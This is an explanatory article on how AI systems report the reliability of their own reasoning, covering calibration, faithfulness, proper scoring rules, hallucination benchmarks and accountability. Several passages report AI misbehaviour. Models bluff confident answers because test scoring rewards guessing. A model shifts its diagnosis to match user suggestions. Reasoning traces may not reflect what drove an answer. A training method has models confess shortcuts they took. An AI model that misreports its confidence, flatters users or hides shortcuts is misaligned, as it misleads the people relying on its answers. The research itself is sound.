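# AI systems that report the reliability of their own reasoning

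## What it means for an AI system to report its own reliability

Many AI systems give some indication of how far a person should trust their answers. They attach a percentage, show the reasoning that came before the answer, or add that they left part of the task undone. A reliability report is anything a system outputs about how likely its answer or reasoning is to be right, or about where it may have gone wrong. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. These models write fluent text whether or not it is true.

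Suppose an office manager asks an assistant whether the firm can leave a supplier's contract before the end of the year. The assistant says it can, with thirty days' notice, and gives its confidence as 90%. It explains that clause 14 governs termination and that the notice period still fits before 31 December. The manager can act on this or check the contract. If the assistant is right about nine times in ten when it writes 90%, the figure can help the manager decide which to do. But the manager learns nothing about this particular answer if the assistant writes 90% beside nearly everything. A separate question is whether the assistant actually used clause 14 to reach its answer.

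"Transparent cognition" is a loose name, not an established technical term, for the aim of making such reports dependable. The nearest established term is system transparency. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review of research on people who work alongside AI, adopts an older definition of it: "the understandability and predictability of the system". The review divides system transparency into display transparency, a live view of what the system is doing, and explainability, an account afterwards of the logic behind an action. The committee expects people to decide mainly by the live view when time is short, and explanations to improve their understanding of the system for next time.

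### Four kinds of report

The manager's 90% is a confidence in an answer. A system can express confidence as a number, as a phrase such as "fairly sure", or by declining to answer, and ideally these forms agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a test in which five small models received the same questions in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two. The three formats produced almost unrelated rankings of the questions, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 26.8% of those cases the model passed on the same question when it had the option. Under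 that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a system that acted on a confidence of 90% would never pass.

A system that reports its confidence in each step of its reasoning can show which part of the work is in doubt. It helps the manager to know that the doubt concerns the notice date and not the choice of clause, and a single figure for the whole answer cannot show this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, call answer-level confidence a coarse signal for this reason. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) adds that scoring each step generally catches more errors than scoring the whole answer, and exposes right answers reached through faulty reasoning.

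A model asked for its confidence in each reasoning step may not give a useful figure. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters follow each step of a mathematical solution with two percentages, one for the chance that the step was right and one for the chance that everything so far was right. A stronger model, given the reference solution, then located the first error in each faulty solution, and its answer matched a blind hand check in 28 of 30 cases. At the first error, the models' average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of one model's errors and at under 2% of the other three models' errors. When Theron replaced the figures at the faulty step with 10%, the models repaired more of their mistakes, but doing the same at a correct step cut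 the solve rate by up to 22.8 points. At least in these small models, which lack the long reasoning training of current frontier systems, inserted low confidence figures affected later reasoning, but the models rarely reported low confidence at their own errors.

When a system explains how it reached an answer, it makes a claim about what caused that answer. Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, imagines a model that diagnoses acid reflux and tends to change its diagnosis to match what the user suggests. A correct account from that model would mention the user's suggestion. If the manager had typed "we can get out of this, can't we?", an account that cites only clause 14 might leave out what decided the answer. The idea is older than current assistants. *Truthful AI* (2021) used the word "self-transparency" for a system's ability to explain its own reasoning.

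An admission of a shortcut or failure, such as "I read only the first twenty pages," describes the system's conduct and is useful even if the answer is right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a proof-of-concept method that trains models to report broken instructions and unintended shortcuts. The model gives this confession separately from its answer, and the confession is rewarded only for honesty. Admitting bad behaviour does not reduce any reward that behaviour earned.

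Different evidence would refute each of these reports. Refuting a confidence of 90% takes many answers, since one in ten should be wrong. Testing a step confidence requires someone to grade the steps. An investigator can test an account of what caused an answer by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the answer changes too. Testing an admission requires a record of what the system did.

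### How a language model produces an answer and a confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* with score *z*ᵢ is

exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If there were only four candidate tokens, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities would be about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

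These figures are the token probabilities. They are easy to read for a multiple-choice question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took the probabilities of the option numbers directly after the word "Answer:". Token probabilities are harder to interpret in longer text because they reflect both which claim the model makes and how it words it. The probability may be split between "thirty days" and "a month", although the manager would act the same way on either. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) combines the token scores in a step into one figure, on some tasks by a simple average. Liu and colleagues point out that a logically flawed step can have high token probability, while a correct but unusual step can have low probability.

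Many models write a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *ConfSpec* (2026) treats a trace as a series of steps, each a run of tokens that makes one coherent move and ends with a blank line. Since each new token depends on all the text before it, the trace can change the answer. But for each token, the network also does a great deal of computation that never appears as words, and the trace need not include the part of that computation that determined the answer.

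When a model states its confidence, it generates that statement as tokens, like the rest of its response. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write a response as a triple (*r*, *a*, *c*), where *r* is the reasoning trace, *a* is the answer, and *c* is a confidence that the model generates with the trace and answer already in its context. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that the position of the confidence matters, because a confidence that comes before the reasoning can draw only on the question.

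*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, concludes from all this that a model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because the confidence a model states does carry some information. Kumaran and colleagues asked four models to rate their own answers in a separate pass. The ratings were worse than token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict which questions the models would later decline, beyond what token probabilities predicted. How much information the ratings carry has to be measured for each system.

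### Calibration and discrimination

The usefulness of a stated confidence depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A system can have either property without the other. Three imaginary systems illustrate this, each answering 100 questions and getting 70 right.

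| System | Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 answers (70 right) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers (54 right); 40% on 40 answers (16 right) | 0 | about 0.79 | 0.15 |
| C | 95% on the same 60 answers; 80% on the same 40 | 0.19 | about 0.79 | about 0.216 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

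ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

System C has a gap of 5 points on 60 answers and 40 points on the other 40 answers, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.19. Systems A and B have no gaps, so their ECE is 0. ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped. Ghosh and colleagues report an ECE of 0.050 for one signal with fifteen groups and 0.034 for the same signal with ten.

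AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. System B has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, the two tie in 708, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 96. The AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. System C ranks the answers in the same order, so it has the same AUROC. Every pair is a tie for system A, so its AUROC is 0.5, which means no discrimination.

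The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It belongs to the "proper" scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it really holds. Because it responds to calibration and discrimination together, it helps to take it apart, and Ghosh and colleagues use a decomposition from weather forecasting to do so:

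Brier = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.

Overall accuracy determines uncertainty, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall 70%, and for B and C it is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Reliability error measures miscalibration, and is zero for A and B and 0.0655 for C. System C's score is therefore 0.21 − 0.06 + 0.0655 = 0.2155, slightly worse than A's 0.21, even though C sorts its answers well and A doesn't sort them at all.

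Suppose that someone using these answers can check one for $1, that a check always finds an error, and that each error they miss costs them $4. Checking is worthwhile whenever 4 × (1 − confidence) is more than 1, that is, whenever confidence is below 75%. With system A, they check all 100 answers, which costs $100. With system B, they check only the 40 doubtful answers and miss six errors among the rest, for a total cost of $64. Both of system C's confidence figures are above 75%, so someone who trusts them checks nothing and misses 30 errors, which cost $120.

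System C can be corrected by rescaling its figures. Anyone with a batch of C's answers whose outcomes are known can find that those it rates at 95% are correct 90% of the time and those it rates at 80% are correct 40% of the time. Substituting the true values produces system B. This keeps the order of the answers, so discrimination does not change. Kumaran and colleagues relied on this when they adjusted token probabilities using 1,000 spare questions. The adjustment lowers ECE and, as they note, does not change AUROC. Rescaling cannot help system A, because all 100 of its answers have the same figure and would still share one afterwards. Improving A requires new information about the individual answers, for instance from token probabilities or from asking each question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

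Real systems can come close to System A. Ghosh and colleagues tested small models on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right, and compared the models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten repeated answers. After calibration, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the models' average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 50%. Agreement among repeated answers had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the wrong signal.

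A model that writes 99% beside every answer does not show which answers are more likely to be right. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) classes this as a failure of validity rather than calibration, because the ranking of the answers is lost when the model states the figure and no later correction can recover it. A more capable model does not necessarily report its reliability better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 frontier models by the Brier score and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated-random baseline.

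### Accuracy and faithfulness

All of these measures compare a report with outcomes, regardless of where the report came from. Faithfulness is the degree to which a report or trace reflects what produced the answer, and a report can be accurate without being faithful.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation of 100,000 questions. One simulated estimator has access only to the difficulty of each question, not to the answer. Its ECE is still perfect, and its AUROC is 0.83, higher than system B's. It would give the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. An assistant that worked like this might correctly report 90% on contract questions because most of them are easy for it, but the manager would get no warning when it misread the clause.

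A model's stated confidence can be faithful to its internal estimate and still be wrong, as when it both estimates and reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. A model may also have a good internal estimate that it doesn't report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy along one direction in the internal activity of the models it examined. The confidence those models stated followed another, almost unrelated direction (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction).

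How much the faithfulness of written reasoning matters depends on how people use it. *Truthful AI* observed that reasoning composed after the fact might still help a person evaluate a claim. If an assistant cites clause 14 of a contract to support its answer, a manager can read the clause without knowing whether it influenced the assistant. Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the reasoning to predict what the system will do next. If the assistant gave a favourable answer because the manager's question hinted at one, it will do the same when the next question contains such a hint, regardless of the terms of that contract. Li therefore asks for more than a plausible description. Training that changes the model's behaviour should also change its description of that behaviour, and the model should describe itself better than a second model could with equal resources and access to the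 same inputs and outputs.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines reliable reasoning as the probability that, in repeated use under stated conditions, a system's conclusions come from reasoning traces that are sound, rest on checked sources, cover the constraints of the task and do not contradict one another when the system claims certainty. By this definition, a correct answer from an invalid trace is still a failure, because the same reasoning may fail on the next case. A system succeeds if it detects a gap in its reasoning and either declines to answer or hands the question to a person.

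### Who answers for the result

People often want reliability reports for the sake of accountability, but definitions of that word vary. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys its use across several disciplines and cites a review that counted 113 distinct conceptions in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. Most of the definitions it collects share the same parts: someone who must give an account, someone entitled to demand it, a domain (the task or power for which the first party answers), and consequences, which may be a penalty but may equally be correction of the error, compensation, or measures to prevent a repetition. The process has three phases: the accountable party supplies information, the two sides debate it, and the party entitled to the account reaches a judgment.

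A reliability report belongs to the information phase of accountability. Cranefield and Oren cite earlier work on public institutions, which found that openness alone does not produce accountability. Publishing information makes an institution more open, and a duty to answer questions creates a soft form of accountability. Full accountability also requires a power to sanction or compensate. If the contract advice proves wrong and the firm loses money, the manager may have to answer to a director, and the assistant's supplier may have to answer to the firm. The assistant's confidence figure would inform both discussions. If it was 60%, the director could fairly ask why nobody read the contract. The supplier would face the harder questions if the assistant had reported 99% confidence in a type of answer it often gets wrong.

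Cranefield and Oren do think that software could become a party to such relationships. In their fictional scenario, a supply robot arrives late in an earthquake zone, and the human operator questions it. The robot gives its route and cites the rule that kept it from requesting a new map. The operator changes the rule and sends supplies by another route. The robot contributes to the first two phases, but what happens to it in the third is closer to a repair than a penalty. When some mapping drones later stop working, the operator's decision to postpone maintenance comes under review. Pan and colleagues are firmer, and warn against treating an AI agent as a moral subject or as "the accountable control itself". They list an incident in which Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. If the chatbot had reported its confidence candidly, a passenger might have checked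 the fare rules, but only the airline could refund the difference.

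## Theory of honest confidence and its limits

A confidence figure must be honest to help someone decide whether to check an answer. Here, a figure is honest when it matches the system's own estimate of its chance of being right, even if that estimate is inaccurate. Developers train and select models by their scores, so the scoring method affects whether a model's figures will be honest.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

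Take a forecaster who thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right and must report a number *q*. Under the Brier score the forecaster loses (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. The expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The reported probability *q* affects the expected loss only through the term (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster believes. This term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting *p*, whatever *p* is, which makes the rule proper. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.2725 by reporting 95% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

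Without the squares, honesty is no longer the best strategy. If the loss is 1 − *q* for a right answer and *q* for a wrong one, the expected loss is *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*. For any *p* above one half, this falls as *q* rises, so the best report is 100%. The forecaster who believes 70% expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

Under another proper rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use this rule in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. Their reason is that if a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the penalty, training should eventually make that easy improvement. They reprint an OpenAI chart showing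 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards whole responses.

A proper rule rewards a forecaster for reporting what it believes, even if the belief is mistaken, and only feedback from many outcomes can correct the belief. The rule fails if anything else about the report earns a reward. Suppose raters give a bonus of 0.2*q* for sounding sure. The forecaster now minimises (*q* − *p*)² − 0.2*q*, and the best report is *p* + 0.1, ten percentage points too high for any belief up to 90%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a real bonus of this kind. The people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and the reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preference.

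### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", and they do not ask how confident the model is. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps to explain why models still produce confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, despite training meant to remove them. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and abstaining scores zero. Some answer always has a chance above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has about one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than leaving the question blank. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

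The paper explains separately where such errors begin and why they persist. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that used a database of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would make no errors of this kind. Later training could teach a language model to abstain in the same way, but the model would then score lower on most tests.

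Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but even there "I don't know" may score below a passable answer that contains a falsehood. They therefore doubt that new tests of hallucination will help much. As long as the main leaderboards count only right answers, a model that always guesses will rank above an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is unsure.

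They propose instead to change the marking of the existing tests. The instructions for each question would state a threshold *t*, and an error would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer would still earn one point and an abstention zero. Answering then pays when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. A threshold of 0.75 would also suit the person in the earlier example who could check an answer for $1 and lost $4 for each missed error, since an unchecked answer was worth using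 only above 75%.

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The main change is that the threshold now appears in the question. When the penalty is hidden, a light one favours bold models and a heavy one favours cautious models, so developers have no agreed target. When it is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold *t* by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates, without asking the model for a percentage.

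The threshold test and the Brier score are closely related. If the marks are multiplied by 1 − *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score of a system that states *q* and answers whenever *q* is above *t* is *q* − *q*²/2 on a question it gets right and −*q*²/2 on one it gets wrong. Doubling these scores gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² and −*q*², which are the Brier losses with the sign reversed and a constant added for right answers. For a fixed set of answers, the averaged threshold score and the Brier score therefore rank confidence reports in the same order. A single threshold suits a developer who knows how much an error will harm the user; otherwise, the Brier score is more suitable.

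OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the test sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The last three columns below show points per 100 questions, calculated by applying the penalty formula to the published percentages.

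| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

Under ordinary marking, o4-mini scores two points higher than the smaller GPT-5 model, although it makes almost three times as many errors. It stays ahead only at thresholds below about 4%. The smaller GPT-5 model was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, and at both thresholds it too would have scored below a program that always abstained. Nobody had told the models about a threshold, however, so the negative scores do not show how they would behave under the new marking. The two models also differ in much besides their willingness to abstain, so the comparison cannot show that test marking caused o4-mini's guesses.

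Under right-or-wrong marking, a model provably gets a higher expected score by guessing than by declining to answer. How much of the bluffing in real models comes from this marking is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how closely developers train towards the tests. Kalai and colleagues also accept that the penalties in their scheme are somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalties would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm varies with the user and the task, and the scheme penalises a wrong date as heavily as ruinous advice. Some research groups have gone further and used a scoring rule as the training reward.

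A model does not need to be very capable to abstain honestly. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when it gets a question in that language. A model that knows some Māori has to work out whether it knows enough to answer, which is harder.

### A calibrated system and a person who knows more

Suppose the scoring has worked and the assistant's confidence is perfectly calibrated. The manager who reads it also knows things about the firm's contracts that the assistant does not. Calibration does not guarantee the two will make good decisions together.

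In a hypothetical example, an assistant reads 200 contracts and gives its confidence that the firm may leave each one early. Some suppliers also signed a side letter, which the assistant has not seen. The manager remembers these letters and is less confident about leaving when there is one. Where the contract has a clear exit clause, the assistant's confidence is 80%, and a side letter usually cancels the clause. Where the wording is vague, its confidence is 60%, and side letters grant an exit about as often as they remove one.

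| | Assistant at 80% | Assistant at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Side letter (manager less confident) | 4 of 20 allow exit (20%) | 30 of 50 allow exit (60%) |
| No side letter (manager more confident) | 76 of 80 allow exit (95%) | 30 of 50 allow exit (60%) |
| All contracts | 80 of 100 allow exit | 60 of 100 allow exit |

The bottom row shows that the assistant is perfectly calibrated. The manager's confidence is sensible too, since 82% of the contracts without a side letter allow an exit and 49% of those with one do. If a wrong decision in either direction is equally bad, the manager should give notice whenever an exit is more likely than not. When there is a side letter, that means giving notice if the assistant's confidence is 60% and holding back if it is 80%. Almost nobody would use the figures like that. The best possible result is 152 right decisions out of 200, but a manager who becomes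 more willing to give notice as the assistant's confidence rises can make at most 142, by holding back whenever there is a side letter.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call a decision-maker rational if higher confidence, from either the person or the system, never turns a decision to act into a decision not to. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the system is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true chances, but every rational way of combining the two falls short of the best possible decisions. This can happen even if the system's confidence is exactly the true probability given everything it can observe. A calibrated 80% is an average over everyone who might see it, so it may be far off for people who have a particular piece of private information.

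To rule this out they add a condition called human alignment. Write *h* for the person's confidence before seeing the system's, *b* for the system's confidence, and *Y* = 1 for the outcome in question, here that an exit is allowed. The two are perfectly aligned if, whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′,

P(*Y* = 1 | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(*Y* = 1 | *h*′, *b*′).

Perfect alignment requires that when both the person and the system are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first group. The contracts break this condition by 40 percentage points, because among those with a side letter the chance of an exit drops from 60% to 20% as the assistant's confidence rises. When the condition holds, some rational policy is always optimal. If it fails only by a small amount α, the loss is also small, at most 2.5α per decision when a right decision scores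 one point and a wrong one scores none.

A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the system separately at each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The assistant would then give 20% for a clear clause when the manager is doubtful and 95% when the manager is not, and a manager who gave notice above 50% would make all 152 right decisions. This requires the manager to state a view before seeing the assistant's, and the assistant needs enough past cases at each level to learn from. The theory also reduces everything the person knows to one number. A manager who remembers a side letter can fetch it and let the assistant read it, which would help far more than adjusting a percentage. The result is most useful when the person has only a hunch, or knowledge that is hard to pass on.

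The first evidence came from existing data on four tasks in which people judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and census records with a classifier's help. People using the classifier outperformed the classifier alone only on the city photographs, where the alignment was closest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution, since the tasks also differ in other ways. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), they report a later experiment with 703 participants. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red, then saw a perfectly calibrated AI confidence and could change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When the first guess was not the best one, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage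 points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

That difference may overstate the effect of alignment, because biasing the cards also changed the quality of the participants' own evidence. A cleaner comparison kept the worst-aligned group's cards and changed only the AI's figures, through multicalibration. This reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong. These results give the theory some support, though the effect was modest and the task was a simple game.

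Alignment may also make it easier for people to learn how to use a system's confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a person who makes many decisions and finds out after each one what the right decision would have been. If the person has five levels of confidence and the system has a hundred, there are 500 combinations, and in general each may need its own rule. With perfect alignment, the person needs only five cut-off points, one for each level of their own confidence, and acts when the system's confidence is above the cut-off for their current level. The total loss while learning then no longer grows with the number of confidence values the system can give. The manager might not benefit, because a manager who decides against giving notice may never find out whether the firm could have left.

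### Whether reliability is enough without trust

Many policy documents call for "trustworthy AI", which seems to require more than accurate confidence. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that people need accurate confidence and that demanding more is a mistake. They define reliability as consistent competence in the past, in the future, and in relevant situations that could have arisen but did not. Moral trustworthiness adds an expectation that the other party will do the right thing for the right reasons. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they hold that acting this way requires either understanding moral norms as norms or feeling their pull, and that present AI systems do neither.

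Their main argument would stand even if future machines could do both. They discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores telephone reports of child maltreatment by predicting how likely a family is to be involved with child welfare services later. Above a certain score an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a human screener decides, using the score as one piece of information, and needs to know when it is wrong. If a morally perfect person supplied the score instead of the tool, the screener would still have to find out whether it was right. Good character does not tell anyone which facts predict neglect, so an amoral expert on those facts would be more useful.

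Dorsch and Deroy think moral trust is appropriate where there is no track record. Someone might let a partner who has never cut hair give them a haircut, because the partner is careful and considerate. A machine-learning system that developers have trained and tested on cases with known outcomes does have a track record, so its users do not need character as a substitute. Dorsch and Deroy therefore propose that the system report its confidence in each score. A screener could then rely more on a score of 18 out of 20 given with 80% confidence than on the same score given with 20% confidence. They would also have the system give an explanation, such as a parent's recent drug charges, and show how far its confidence would fall without those charges. They prefer the name "reliability score" to "confidence score", which they think makes the machine sound too human.

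A published commentary accepts much of this but denies that it makes trust unnecessary. The training data may be old, contain too few cases of the kind that matters, or leave out some groups of people, and new cases always differ from it to some extent. Someone must also decide which score to report, and a poor choice can mislead. The problem is worse for general-purpose language models, because people use them for countless untested tasks, and a general benchmark score is a poor guide to performance on any one of them. Dorsch and Deroy had anticipated this objection, arguing that nobody should deploy a system on tasks for which it lacks the necessary training. The commentary answers that people will do so anyway, often without realising how much is at stake. It concludes that a morally trustworthy machine, if anyone could build one, might still have some role, but does not claim that such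 a machine is possible or would be the best solution.

The proposal also treats two different kinds of score as one. Dorsch and Deroy count the F1 score as a measure of the system's confidence. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are genuine) and recall (the share of genuine cases that the system flags). A system with 80% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of about 0.69, and this value is the same for every call the screener receives. It can help an agency choose between tools, but the screener cannot use it to decide which scores to doubt. The example of 80% against 20% requires a separate probability for each case, which many systems also produce.

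Even a separate probability describes a group of past cases, but the screener has to judge one new family. In the contract example, a contract with a clear clause and a side letter belongs to the group that the assistant puts at 80%, and 80% of that group allow an exit. It also belongs to the smaller group of contracts with both a clear clause and a side letter, of which 20% allow an exit. The smaller group is more relevant but holds only 20 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is wide, from about 8% to 42%, compared with 71% to 87% for the larger group. An even narrower group would fit the new case better but contain fewer cases. The screener has the same problem, because the tool's score rises with the number of reports and parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly. A screener who recognises such a dispute has good reason to place the case in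 a different group from the one the score is based on.

The commentary is therefore right that reliability scores leave a gap, even for systems with a good track record. But Dorsch and Deroy argue more convincingly about what would fill it. A morally sensitive assistant that had never seen the side letter would be just as wrong about the contract. It might ask whether there were other documents, but a developer can build that question into a system that has no morals.

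Character would matter more for candour, since a person of integrity admits doubt even when nobody can check. Where the outcomes become known, a proper scoring rule can encourage the same candour without relying on character. It cannot do so for open-ended work whose results nobody verifies, and the commentary's case is strongest there. With present systems, any moral trust in that situation has to be placed in people, an alternative the commentary lists. The manager cannot tell from the 80% figure whether it covers contracts with side letters, but can ask the supplier which contracts it used to test the assistant.

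## Benchmarks that compare stated confidence with correct answers

The supplier can show that the assistant's stated confidence of 80% is reliable only by comparing many such figures with known outcomes. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used a typical design. They asked eleven models the same questions, requesting an answer and the probability that it was right. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and the probability of its chosen option counted as its confidence. The researchers marked the answers against the key, sorted them into ten equal bands of confidence, plus an eleventh for exactly 100%, and calculated ECE from the bands. Other studies use the Brier score or AUROC instead.

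Testers must also decide how to treat replies that contain no usable answer. ConfidenceBench, the test of 15 frontier models by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, counts them as random guesses at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. Michael and colleagues left them out, including 54 replies such as "maybe", and kept only the questions that every model had answered in the right format. This cut their set of logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

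Mistakes in the answer key can make a model look overconfident, because they cause confident correct answers to be marked wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave two models 100 trivia questions and checked every answer that the key marked wrong. After they corrected the marking and dropped one disputed question, one model's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and the other's from 88% to 92%.

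### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance. Across all their question sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Overconfidence was worst on hard tests, while most models were underconfident on easy ones. The table shows three of the models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and two reasoning models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Each cell gives accuracy, then average stated confidence.

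| Question set | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (law school admission test) | 36% / 86% | 45% / 71% | 97% / 82% |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% / 93% | 84% / 92% | 86% / 83% |
| School science | 97% / 92% | 97% / 92% | 98% / 83% |
| Reading passages (college admission test) | 93% / 79% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 76% |

GPT-4o got most of the logic puzzles wrong and nearly all of the reading passages right, but it was more confident about the puzzles. The puzzles were easy for o3, but it was underconfident about them.

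Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that always states 80% confidence is underconfident by 15 points on a test where it gets 95% right, and overconfident by 30 points on a test where it gets 50% right.

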